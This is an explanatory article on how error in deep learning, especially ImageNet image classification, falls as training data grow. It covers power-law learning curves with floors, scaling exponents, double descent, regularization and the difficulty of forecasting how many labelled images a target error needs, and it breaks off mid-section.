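# Does more training data reliably improve deep learning? Error curves, the cost of labelling images, and augmentation as a substitute

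## How the effect of more data is measured

Deep learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. It uses a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes those numbers until the network's outputs match answers that people have supplied. The trained network is called the model, and the examples with their answers are the labelled training set. In image classification, where the model names what a photograph shows, each example is a photograph and the name of an object in it. Many engineers expect a larger training set to give a better model, but people write most of the labels, so engineers also need to know how much better the model will be.

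A model can score well on its training images by memorising them. Researchers therefore keep a held-out test set of labelled images that are not used in training. The share of these that the model gets wrong estimates its generalization error, which is its error rate on new examples.

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the dataset has 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories. Most experiments use the subset from a yearly competition, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images.

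Each competition image has one label, even when it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph that shows both a strawberry and an apple but is labelled "strawberry". Top-1 error is the share of images whose label differs from the model's first guess, and top-5 error is the share whose label is missing from its first five guesses. A model that guesses "apple" first and "strawberry" second is therefore wrong on this photograph under top-1 error but not under top-5 error. If the first guess misses on 240 of 1,000 test photographs and all five guesses miss on 70, top-1 error is 24% and top-5 error is 7%.

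The competition's organisers chose top-5 error in 2012, after finding that both measures ranked the entrants the same way. Top-1 has since become more common. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes top-1 accuracy on ImageNet as still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, although a third of the images checked for the paper have more than one valid label.

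### The learning curve

Researchers measure the effect of more data by training the same kind of model on increasingly large training sets, such as 1,000 images, then 2,000, then 4,000, and scoring each version on the same test set. They use several sizes because the error at one size doesn't show how more data would change it. Plotting generalization error against the number of training examples gives the learning curve.

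Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give an exact definition of the learning curve. Let S be a training set of n examples drawn at random from some source, let A be the learning procedure, and let R(A(S)) be the average error of the resulting model on new examples from the same source. The learning curve is the average of R(A(S)) over all possible draws of n examples, as a function of n. The average is needed because one draw of 1,000 photographs may produce a better model than another. In practice, researchers use only a few draws. For example, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, trained four classifiers on four separate quarters of the data and scored all four. Because the training and test examples must come from the same source, the definition does not cover a model trained on studio photographs and then used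 on blurred ones from a phone.

Many people also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training time, meaning the number of passes the training procedure has made over a fixed set of examples. Viering and Loog call that plot a training curve. A learning curve uses only the final error of each training run. When a training curve goes flat, more passes over the same photographs will not help, but adding new photographs still might. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, distinguishes a third usage, error as a joint function of model size, data and computing power, and attributes much confusion in the field to mixing the three.

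### The power law and its floor

Most learning curves drop steeply at first and then ever more gently. The formula that researchers usually fit to them is

error = a × n^(−b) + c

where n is the number of training examples. The number a sets the overall height of the curve. The exponent b sets how fast error falls as data grow. The constant c is the irreducible error, the floor below which more data of the same kind cannot bring the error. Without c, the formula is a pure power law.

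A power law is easy to recognise because it is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Taking logarithms of error = a × n^(−b) gives log(error) = log(a) − b × log(n), so the line has slope −b. If the error has a floor c, the line flattens as the error approaches c.

Hoiem and colleagues found that the formula fit their results for image classifiers very closely, with an R² of 0.998 (1 would be perfect). Viering and Loog compared studies from across machine learning and found that a power law with a floor often fit best, but that exponential curves fit better in some settings. They called the power law only a good candidate for deep networks, because few studies had tested it against other formulas.

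The formula also describes only part of a real curve. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a large study from the Chinese company Baidu, divides the curve into three regions.

At the left end of the error curve, there is too little data to beat guessing. Guessing among 1,000 equally common categories is wrong 99.9% of the time, and on ImageNet the Baidu networks did hardly better until they had roughly 25 images per category. The power law fails here because it gives errors above 100% at small enough n.

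Then comes the power-law region, where error falls steadily and each doubling of the data has the same proportional effect.

With enough training data, the error curve levels off at a floor. Part of this remaining error comes from the task itself, since some photographs are too ambiguous for even the best possible rule to name them all correctly. Wrong labels also raise the floor. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the original labels on ImageNet's validation images to be incorrect. As of 2017, Hestness and colleagues had seen this floor on toy problems but not on any real task.

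A curve can also flatten because the model is too small to learn from more data. In the Baidu speech recognition tests, a model with 1.7 million adjustable numbers stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A larger model removes this kind of plateau. Hestness and colleagues therefore mostly plot results for the best model they could find at each data size, which reflects the value of the data better than a curve for one fixed model.

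The floor, c, is the least reliable number in the formula, so a published value for it is weak evidence that a system has reached its limit. When Hoiem and colleagues refitted one classifier's curve 100 times, with small random changes to four measured points, the error at the full data size barely changed but the predicted floor varied widely. The same problem appears when the formula is fitted to curves that plot error against model size or computing power. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that independent estimates of the floor differ greatly and become reliable only once the curve has begun to flatten. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, fitted the formula to simulated curves whose true floor was zero, and in some cases the fitted floor accounted for more than 90% of the error.

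### What doubling the data buys

Suppose for the moment that the floor is zero, so that error(n) = a × n^(−b). With twice the data,

error(2n) = a × (2n)^(−b) = 2^(−b) × a × n^(−b) = 2^(−b) × error(n).

Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−b). This factor doesn't depend on a or n, so the tenth doubling lowers the error by the same proportion as the first. But each doubling needs twice as many new examples as the one before.

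To halve the error, one needs k times the data, where k^(−b) = 1/2. Solving for k gives k = 2^(1/b).

If error is proportional to n^(−b), where n is the number of training images, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. With b = 0.5, that is 2², or 4 times as much. A model with 20% error after 100,000 images would reach 10% with 400,000 and 5% with 1.6 million. With b = 0.07, halving the error takes about 2^14.3, or 20,000, times as much data, so a model starting from the same point would need about 2 billion images to reach 10%.

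| Exponent b | Fall in error when the data double | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 19% | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 7% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.07 | 5% | about 20,000 times |

The table's extremes are realistic. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) reports a median exponent of 0.495 for older methods on tables of figures, while the deep networks of Hestness and colleagues had exponents from about 0.07 to 0.35. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), a study of satellite images, reports a still smaller exponent of 0.03 over a range from 5,000 to 1 million images. By the formula, that 200-fold increase in data removes only about 15% of the loss above the floor, where loss is the score that training is meant to lower.

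An error floor c increases the data needed to halve the error, because the doubling rule then holds only for the part of the error above c. Halving the total error from a starting value E takes ((E − c) / (E/2 − c))^(1/b) times the data. For example, if E = 20% and b = 0.5, halving the error takes 4 times the data with no floor and (15/5)² = 9 times with a floor of 5%. With a floor of 10% or more, no amount of data of the same kind can halve it.

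An exponent also depends on how error is measured. For the same networks on ImageNet, Hestness and colleagues found exponents of about 0.31 for top-1 error and 0.49 for top-5 error. By the halving rule, halving top-1 error takes about 9 times the data, while halving top-5 error takes about 4 times. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) adds that exponents for error rates are not directly comparable with exponents for cross-entropy, a common loss that depends on how much probability the model gave to the right answer. Published exponents can therefore be compared directly only when they describe the same measure.

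### Three meanings of "reliably"

"More data reliably improves deep learning" can mean that error always falls, that it falls by a predictable amount, or that the fall is worth the cost of the extra data. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

Viering and Loog call a learning curve well-behaved if adding one more training example never raises average error. Real curves can break this condition. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) built a database of curves for 28 learning methods across 265 datasets. For each curve, they found the largest rise in error from any smaller training set to any larger one, then tested whether chance could explain it. They ran a similar test for diminishing returns, meaning that added data help less and less. About 14% of the curves clearly failed at least one test. The datasets were tables and most of the methods were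 not neural networks, so the percentage does not carry over to deep learning on images, but the result is a reason to check whether error falls steadily as data are added.

Prediction is a separate matter, because a curve may fall at every step and still surprise the person paying for the data. Solving the power law for n gives the size of training set that a target error requires:

n = ((target − c) / a)^(−1/b)

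The power −1/b magnifies mistakes in the estimate of how much data is needed. With no floor, misjudging the error by 1% of its value misjudges the data by about 2% if b is 0.5, and by about 14% if b is 0.07. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on ImageNet, using a model that needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. The paper fitted four formulas, including the power law, to results from up to 600,000 images. The predicted accuracies were off by 1 to 6%, while the predicted data requirements were off by 120,000 to 310,000 images. The worst shortfall was about a third of what the model needed. Fits to 125,000 images were much further off. A formula that predicts accuracy fairly well may therefore still be a poor guide to how many images are needed.

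Whether a fall in error is worth its cost depends on prices as well as on the curve. In the power-law region, one more example lowers the error by about a × b × n^(−b−1), and labelling is worthwhile while that gain is worth more than the label costs. With b = 0.5, when the training set is ten times as large, each further example lowers the error by about 1/32 as much, but its label costs the same. Labels can be expensive. Mahmood and colleagues cite 15 to 40 seconds to outline a single object, so labelling 100,000 street scenes with ten cars in each would take between 170 and 460 days of uninterrupted work. A follow-up, *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022), treats the decision as a budgeting problem in which the designer looks for the cheapest way to reach a required score. The designer buys data in rounds and re-evaluates the model after each round before deciding how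 much more to buy.

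## What theory predicts, and when it allows extra data to raise the error

For simple problems, statistical theory predicts that error falls as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), where n is the number of training examples. Deep networks usually improve more slowly, and researchers disagree about why. Theory also describes cases where adding examples raises the error, even though every example comes from the same source as the test set.

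### The classical rates

A coin flip shows where the two rates come from. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, and the learner estimates p as the share of heads in n flips. The variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n, so its typical distance from p is the square root:

typical error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a fair coin, this error is 0.05 after 100 flips, 0.025 after 400 and 0.005 after 10,000. Quadrupling the flips halves the error, so the exponent is 0.5. If we measure error as squared distance instead, the average is p(1 − p)/n and the exponent is 1.

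Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that almost any model with a fixed number of adjustable numbers has the same two exponents once the examples outnumber them. Cross-entropy behaves like squared distance near its minimum, so its exponent is 1. Viering and Loog cite a result that, under standard fitting methods, the cross-entropy of a model with k adjustable numbers and n training examples exceeds its floor by about k/(2n). With 1,000 adjustable numbers and 100,000 examples, the excess would be about 0.005.

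These results assume that the examples are independent draws from one source. As Hestness and colleagues point out, they also assume either that some model in the family can represent the correct rule or that the training set is much larger than the model's capacity. Deep networks often have more parameters than training examples, and nobody can check whether a given network could represent the correct rule for labelling photographs.

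Other theoretical results set upper limits on the error for the worst possible source of data. These limits also fall with exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the real curve can lie far below them. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives each new item the label of the most similar training example. If two equally common classes lie far apart, it mislabels an item only when all n training examples come from the other class. Its average error is therefore 2^(−n), or about 0.1% after ten examples.

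Deep networks, by contrast, usually improve more slowly with extra data than the classical rates predict, with exponents below 0.5. Hestness and colleagues tried to reproduce the theory's conditions in a translation task, using networks of fixed size and the theory's error measure. They found exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, where the theory predicted 0.5.

### Why real curves fall more slowly

One explanation is that real data vary in many ways at once. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but photographs of real things are only a small subset of the possible lists. The intrinsic dimension of the data, d, is the number of independent directions in which they vary within that subset.

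*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives an exponent from d, the dimension of the data manifold. If a model divides the manifold into N cells of width s and fits a simple rule inside each, halving s takes 2^d times as many cells, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. Common networks fit a linear function in each cell. Its error on a smooth curve is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d), the loss falls as N^(−4/d). The exponent, 4/d, is 0.5 for d = 8 and 0.1 for d = 40.

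In that derivation, N is the number of parameters in the model, and the data are unlimited. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, make the corresponding argument for the number of examples. The distance from a new image to the nearest of n training images shrinks as n^(−1/d), and a smooth model that is right at the training image can't be far wrong nearby. They prove that under these conditions the loss falls at least as fast as n^(−1/d), and they expect it to fall roughly as n^(−4/d) in typical cases.

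The prediction works well on artificial data. Sharma and Kaplan built random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs and trained "student" networks to copy them, which let them control d. The exponents for model size were close to 4/d, and Bahri and colleagues found the same for the number of examples.

On real data, researchers must first estimate d from the distances between neighbouring examples inside a trained network, a method that Sharma and Kaplan found fairly accurate only up to about d = 20. Their predicted exponent for model size matched the measured one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. For a language model, the measured exponent implied d = 53, but the direct estimate was above 90. The theory allows for this gap, because a rule with simple structure can be easier to learn than d suggests, but that also makes the theory a poor forecasting tool.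 The exponent for the number of training images matters most to someone buying labels, and Bahri and colleagues describe its match on standard image sets as "less clear".

Bahri and colleagues also show that when the training set is much larger than the model, the loss approaches its limit at the classical rate of 1/n, whatever the data. They confirmed this exponent of 1 on networks with only about 1,000 parameters. When the model is much larger than the training set, the slower exponent tied to d applies. Two similar rules for model size make four regimes in all. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that the slow exponent applies to whichever of data and model size is the bottleneck, while the other has an exponent of 1. A small network can therefore approach its limit quickly as data is added.

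Bahri and colleagues also merged the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a related image set, into fewer, broader ones. This changed the error but not the exponent, whereas adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images did change the exponent. In these tests, the rate of improvement depended more on the images than on how finely the labels divided them.

Hutter offers a different explanation, in which error persists because the learner must meet each rare case once. His learner is a lookup table. It remembers the label of every item it has seen and fails on every item it has not. If item i turns up with probability θᵢ, the chance that n examples all miss it is (1 − θᵢ)^n, so

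expected error = Σ θᵢ × (1 − θᵢ)^n

With m equally common items this is about e^(−n/m), which falls much faster than a power law. But real frequencies are often very uneven. Suppose the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+t)), where a smaller t means that rare items make up more of the total. After n examples the learner has probably seen the items with frequencies above 1/n and missed most of the others. The cutoff is at rank n^(1/(1+t)), approximately. Items beyond rank r make up a share of cases proportional to r^(−t), so the error is proportional to n^(−t/(1+t)).

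The exponent is 0.5 for t = 1 and 0.09 for t = 0.1, so the formula can produce exponents as small as those measured on deep networks. Hutter tested the formula on simulated data, which it fitted almost perfectly, and on the words of a book. The error on the book eventually fell faster than the power law because the book has a finite vocabulary. He calls the lookup table "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model". No two photographs are identical, and the table cannot use one photograph of a strawberry to recognise another.

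Later work makes the idea more plausible for networks that do generalise. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies networks trained on artificial data in which each class produces large features and those produce smaller ones. When some features are much rarer than others, the classification error falls with Hutter's exponent, t/(1+t), but only after a long initial phase. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives an equivalent formula and compares it with experiments at five values of t. The predicted exponents ranged from 0.231 to 0.524, and the measured ones were about 0.015 higher on average.

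In these tests the value of t was known. Predicting an exponent from real data before training is harder. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, did this for text by measuring how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance and how much easier the next word becomes to guess as the preceding text gets longer. With no adjustable constants, their formula closely matched the curves of language models trained on two collections of text. Both measurements depend on word order, so the formula does not carry over directly to labelled photographs.

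Researchers have also not settled whether the data determine the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) calls it a popular suggestion that power laws in the data cause power laws in the error. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that general features of training fix the exponent, and that changes to the data or the network alter only the height of the curve. By contrast, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that an exponent can depend on how researchers preprocess the data. The noise experiment on CIFAR-10 also counts against a fixed exponent for small image sets, but it is weaker evidence about the very large training runs that the universality proposal draws on, which use each example about once.

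### How one more example can raise the error

All of these accounts describe falling error curves, but more data can also make a model worse. The risk is greatest when the model can only just fit its training set. A straight line shows why. It has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height at x = 0. Suppose the true value is zero everywhere, but each measurement is off by 0.1 in one direction or the other.

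Many lines pass through a single measurement of 0.1 at x = 1. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one whose slope and intercept have the smallest sum of squares, which makes both 0.05. At x = 4 this line predicts 0.25, which is not far from the true value.

A second measurement, −0.1 at x = 1.1, leaves only one line that passes through both points. It has a slope of −2 and predicts −5.9 at x = 4. The model can no longer fit the data with a gentler line, so two small measurement errors cause a large prediction error.

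After a third measurement, 0.1 at x = 5, no line can pass through all the points. The best-fitting line is almost flat and predicts 0.07 at x = 4. The error has gone from 0.25 to 5.9 to 0.07. When an error curve falls, climbs to a peak and falls again as examples are added, researchers call it sample-wise double descent.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, works through a larger case with d = 1,000 inputs and noise with a variance of 0.01. With fewer examples than inputs, the average squared error above the unavoidable noise is approximately

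excess error = (1 − n/d) + 0.01 × n/(d − n)

The first term comes from the part of the true rule that the examples do not yet determine, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term comes from fitting the noise, and it grows without limit as n approaches d. Near that point, a new example lies almost entirely in directions that earlier examples already cover, so the model can fit that example's noise only by putting a large weight on the small part that is new.

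The excess error starts at 1 with no data, falls to a minimum of 0.19 at 900 examples, and rises back to 1 by 990. Beyond 1,000 examples it falls as 0.01 × d/(n − d), where n is the number of examples and d is 1,000, which gives 0.01 at 2,000 examples. Someone with 900 examples would need to add more than about 150 to improve the model. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives confidence intervals for this kind of regression and shows, under certain assumptions, that the rise is not just due to chance in which examples were drawn.

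Deep networks can behave in the same way. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) define a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples on which it can reach almost zero training error. They expect that extra data can raise the error when the training set is about that size. To test this, they trained translation networks of many sizes on 4,000 and on 18,000 examples. The larger training set usually gave better results, but it gave worse ones for some networks that could easily fit 4,000 examples and could only just fit 18,000.

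The image results were milder. On CIFAR-10, with 10% or 20% of the labels deliberately made wrong, training on four times as many images brought no improvement for networks within a certain range of sizes. Networks clearly smaller or larger than that did improve. An engineer who tested only one network size in that range might wrongly conclude that more images would not help.

### Regularization and early stopping

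The usual reply is that these experiments leave out a standard precaution. Regularization means changing the training so that it discourages extreme models, most simply by adding a penalty for large adjustable numbers. In the straight-line example, the penalty could be 0.1 times the sum of the squared slope and the squared height. The second measurement then helps:

| Measurements | Error at x = 4, no penalty | Error at x = 4, with penalty |
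|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

According to Viering and Loog, *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves that the peak disappears in linear regression if the inputs vary equally in every direction and the penalty has the best possible strength. They also warn that performance is very sensitive to that strength, so adding a penalty without tuning it may not be enough.

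Early stopping, which means ending training when the error on held-out examples is lowest, also helps because it keeps the network from fitting the noise. Nakkiran and colleagues saw no case in which more data hurt a network stopped at the best moment, although they knew of no reason why it could not happen. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little practical relevance, since ordinary training practice should prevent it. That argument concerns the related peak in error as models grow, and Nakkiran and colleagues found one such peak on CIFAR-100 that survived early stopping. Still, the evidence suggests that double descent is unlikely to make a carefully tuned image classifier worse with more data. The risk is higher for a team that keeps the same network size and training settings while its dataset grows.

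### Other curves that rise

Viering and Loog catalogue several further ways in which average error can rise with more data. The first such rise reported in the literature, in 1989, was a peak like the one above. Error can also peak more than once. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reviews earlier work in which noisy labels and the network's nonlinearity each produced a separate peak, and reports additional peaks when the data are mixed.

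Viering and Loog use the term "dipping" for error that falls at first, then rises and never returns to its minimum. It can happen only when no model in the family can represent the correct rule and training optimises something other than the final score. A small sample may then produce a good model by luck, while a very large one reliably produces a model that is best by the training measure but poor by the final score. Image classifiers usually meet the second condition, because engineers train them on cross-entropy and judge them on error rate. A network flexible enough to represent the correct rule avoids dipping, provided the training measure is a suitable substitute for error rate.

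Adding training data can temporarily raise a learner's error even when the learner optimises the same measure used to evaluate it. Viering and Loog describe proofs of this for several common measures of error. The rise can occur at any training-set size, so it cannot be explained by the model being only just able to fit its training data. In one experiment, regularization made the rise worse.

The coin gives another example. Suppose a learner begins by treating every value of p as equally likely, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the coin is fair, this estimate happens to be exactly right, so the first flip can only make it worse. The estimate moves to 1/3 or 2/3, and the average cross-entropy rises from 0.693 to 0.752. With enough flips, the estimate approaches 1/2 again.

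### What theory can guarantee

If a learner starts from correct assumptions and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, more data never makes it worse on average across all the problems its assumptions allow. More data can still make it worse on a particular problem, as the coin example shows.

Changing the training procedure gives a more practical guarantee. Viering and Loog describe a method that trains a new model whenever data arrive, compares it with the old one on held-out examples, and replaces the old one only if the new one is significantly better. With high probability, the error then never rises. Learning may be slower, however, because the test sometimes rejects a better model. Later work proved that any classifier can be converted into one whose average error rate never increases.

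Guarantees about how fast error falls are much weaker. Viering and Loog report a proof by Bousquet and colleagues that, when some model in the family is perfect, the best possible learner's error curve has one of three shapes: exponential, a power law, or a decline that can be arbitrarily slow. The slow case includes families broad enough to contain every possible rule. Without some assumption about the photographs, no theorem can predict how much the next 100,000 will reduce the error.

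## Controlled experiments on growing training sets

Theory does not give the exponent for a new collection of photographs, so researchers measure it by training models on increasingly large subsets of a labelled dataset. The results show what the error would have been if the dataset had been smaller.

Hestness and colleagues first shuffle the dataset so that any part of it resembles the whole. If ImageNet's files were stored by category, the first tenth of the unshuffled dataset would hold only about 100 of the 1,000 categories. They then take training subsets that roughly double in size, such as 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the examples, until the largest is 100 to 1,000 times the smallest. In a nested design, each subset contains all the smaller ones, so two neighbouring subsets differ only by the added examples. The researchers test every model on the same held-out images.

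Hestness and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of layers and units on each subset and kept the one with the lowest held-out error, so that networks too small for the data would not flatten the curve. They also switched off weight decay, a common form of regularization, to see which networks were large enough to overfit. The project used about 50 years of GPU time, and the longest runs took six weeks.

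The experiments often used the same held-out examples to choose the best network and to measure its error, which makes the reported errors a little too low. The slope of the error curve depends on the ratio between errors at different training set sizes, so a similar bias at every size would hardly change it.

### Seven curves from four fields

Hestness and colleagues ran this experiment on image classification, speech recognition, translation and language modelling (predicting the next word or character of a text). Part of every curve followed a power law, but the slopes differed greatly. The last two columns below show the results of applying the halving rule to the curves' exponents.

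| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Fall when the data double | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | top-5 error | 0.488 | 29% | 4.1 times |
| ImageNet | cross-entropy | 0.350 | 22% | 7.2 times |
| ImageNet | top-1 error | 0.309 | 19% | 9.4 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Translation | wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 8% | 220 times |
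| Predicting characters | cross-entropy | 0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting words | cross-entropy | 0.066 | 4% | 36,000 times |

The figures for text are far beyond what the team could test. Cross-entropy on text has a floor above zero because nobody can predict every next word, so halving it may be impossible with any amount of data.

The image experiment used ResNets, networks with shortcut connections that let information skip some layers. They had 10 to 200 layers and 89,000 to 121 million adjustable parameters. The training subsets ranged from one image per category to 800 per category, which is 62% of ImageNet's training images. The networks also trained on flipped and recoloured copies, so the exponents describe training with some data augmentation.

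A network with 40% top-1 error at 400 images per category would need 9.4 times as many, or roughly 3,800, to reach 20%. ImageNet has about 1,280 per category, too few to test that forecast in the experiment.

These exponents also rest on a narrower range of training-set sizes than it seems. Below about 25 images per category the networks did hardly better than guessing, so the power law covers only 25 to 800. Over those five doublings, an exponent of 0.309 reduces the error to about a third of its starting value. The straight-line fit is good evidence that the trend would continue for a sixth doubling, but much weaker evidence that it would continue through a tenth.

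The number of parameters in the best ResNet also grew with the data, in proportion to n^0.573, where n is the number of images, so doubling the images required about 1.5 times as many parameters. The computation required therefore rises faster than the number of images, because each image also passes through a larger network.

On the largest subsets, errors tended to drift above the straight line. In the language experiments, Hestness and colleagues treated this as a sign of poor training settings and closed much of the gap by trying other batch sizes (the number of examples per adjustment of the network) and learning rates (which set how large each adjustment is). Their curves therefore show what well-tuned networks can do, and an engineer who doubles the data but keeps the old settings may gain less than the curves predict. The role of tuning also makes it harder to tell whether a bend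 in the curve is real or the result of a badly trained network.

### Does a better network change the slope?

Hestness and colleagues concluded that improvements to a network lower the whole curve but do not change its slope. In speech recognition, the curves for two quite different designs had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296. For predicting words, three designs had almost identical exponents, although their errors differed. When the team changed the optimizer for a character model, the error fell by about 5% and the exponent hardly changed.

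If this holds generally, a better design has the same effect as multiplying the training data by a fixed factor. For a design that cuts the error by 10% at every training-set size, that factor is 0.9^(−1/b), which is 1.4 for top-1 error on ImageNet and about 5 for predicting words. Engineers could also compare designs on a small subset and expect the ranking to hold on the full dataset. Hestness and colleagues warn that this works only above the guessing region, and that a badly configured network may do no better than guessing even when it has enough data to improve.

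The evidence for images is limited, because ResNets were the only image networks in the study. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) compared a smaller and a larger network from each of three families. They pre-trained the networks on a private Google collection of 300 million web images, then gave them a few labelled images per category from another dataset. Within each family, the larger network had the steeper curve, so a slope measured on a small network may not predict the slope for a large one well. This doesn't directly contradict Hestness and colleagues, who let the network grow with the data instead of comparing fixed sizes.

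### Predicting from data and model size together

Searching for the best network at every data size is expensive. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, avoided the search by putting both sizes into one formula. With n for the number of training examples and m for the number of adjustable numbers in the network, its core is

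s = n^(−p) + k × m^(−q) + c

The term n^(−p) shrinks as data are added, and k × m^(−q) shrinks as the network grows. The constant c remains however large the dataset and network become. If the network is so small that k × m^(−q) is much larger than n^(−p), extra images barely change the total. Hestness and colleagues saw this plateau in small speech networks.

The sum s becomes very large when n or m is tiny, whereas a real error rate stops at the level of guessing. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore convert it with

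error = g × s / √(s² + h²)

where g is the error from guessing, which is 99.9% on ImageNet, and h sets where learning begins. When s is much larger than h, the fraction is close to 1 and the error is close to g. When s is much smaller than h, the error is roughly proportional to s, which brings back the power laws and the floor.

They tested the formula on six image datasets and three collections of text. On ImageNet, the training sets ranged from 1/64 of the images to all of them, and the networks ranged from 1/4,096 of full size to full size. They changed only the width of the network and kept every other training setting fixed. Each dataset gave 42 to 49 combinations of data and model size, and the formula has at most six constants to fit. When they held out a tenth of the combinations at a time, the predicted errors were off by less than 1% on average, with a standard deviation below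 5%. These percentages are relative, so a 5% deviation from a 30% error rate is 1.5 percentage points.

Most of those held-out combinations lay between ones used to fit the formula. In a harder test, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula only to ImageNet results from networks at most 1/16 of full size, trained on at most 1/8 of the images, then predicted the results for all the larger combinations. The predictions were 4.5% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. On a large collection of Wikipedia text, they were off by 0.5% on average.

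The forecasts were poor when the small networks were not yet clearly better than guessing. This happened on three of the smaller datasets, which cover textures, aircraft types and human actions and have between about 5,600 and 13,000 images. A team with a few thousand images and many categories is in the same position. It has the most to gain from a forecast, but its error curve may not yet contain enough information for one.

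A fitted exponent also depends on the rest of the formula. For top-1 error on ImageNet, Rosenfeld and colleagues obtained a data exponent of 0.75, while Hestness and colleagues obtained 0.309 with the same measure and the same family of networks. The main difference is that Rosenfeld and colleagues used separate terms for the network's size and the floor, which they estimated at about 20% error. An exponent of 0.75 means that 2.5 times the data halves the part of the error due to limited data, but not the total error, which cannot fall below the floor. Using a published exponent to plan a data purchase therefore requires the rest of the formula.

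### A forecast that goes below the floor

A made-up case shows what happens when the formula leaves out the floor. Let the true curve for an image classifier be

error = 0.05 + 2 × n^(−0.3)

The true error is 17.6% at 10,000 images and 11.3% at 100,000. An engineer who knows only these two results draws a straight line through them on logarithmic axes. On this line, ten times the data multiplies the error by 0.643, which gives an exponent of 0.19. For 10 million images, 100 times more than 100,000, the engineer predicts an error of 11.3% × 0.643², or 4.7%. The true error there is 6.6%, and no number of images of this kind can lower it to the forecast, because it always stays above 5%.

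An error of two percentage points may seem tolerable, but the mistake in the number of images is much larger:

| Target error | Images needed according to the pure power law | Images really needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 610,000 | 1.2 million |
| 7% | 1.2 million | 4.6 million |
| 6% | 2.7 million | 47 million |
| 5% | 7.1 million | no number is enough |

A third measurement would reveal the problem. At 1,000 images the straight line gives 27.4% and the true error is 30.2%, so the curve is already bending. With three errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ at sizes that grow by the same factor, the engineer can solve for the floor:

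c = (e₁ × e₃ − e₂²) / (e₁ + e₃ − 2 × e₂)

With exact values, the formula gives a floor of 5%. But with 5,000 test images, chance can easily shift an error rate of 17.6% by half a percentage point. If the middle measurement is half a point too high, the formula gives a floor of 2.6% and a forecast of 5.3% at 10 million images. If it is half a point too low, the floor is 6.7% and the forecast is 7.6%. Adding a floor removes the systematic mistake, but the forecast is still very sensitive to noise.

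### The curve that fits best may forecast badly

Researchers often choose a formula by how closely it fits the points they have. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that researchers should instead fit the formula to the smaller training runs and judge it by how well it predicts the largest ones.

Their main example is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They tracked its error on ImageNet, with ten labelled images per category, as it saw more pre-training images. Power laws with a floor and exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the early part of the curve almost equally well. An exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but 0.40 gave the best forecast of the later part. By the halving rule, halving the error above the floor takes 18 times the data with an exponent of 0.24 and less than 6 times with 0.40. But when two such curves match the same early points,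 the one with the smaller exponent has the lower floor and keeps falling for longer. The best-fitting curve was therefore too optimistic about the later results, like the pure power law in the worked example.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also proposed a more flexible formula:

(error − c) / (g − error)^r = a × n^(−b)

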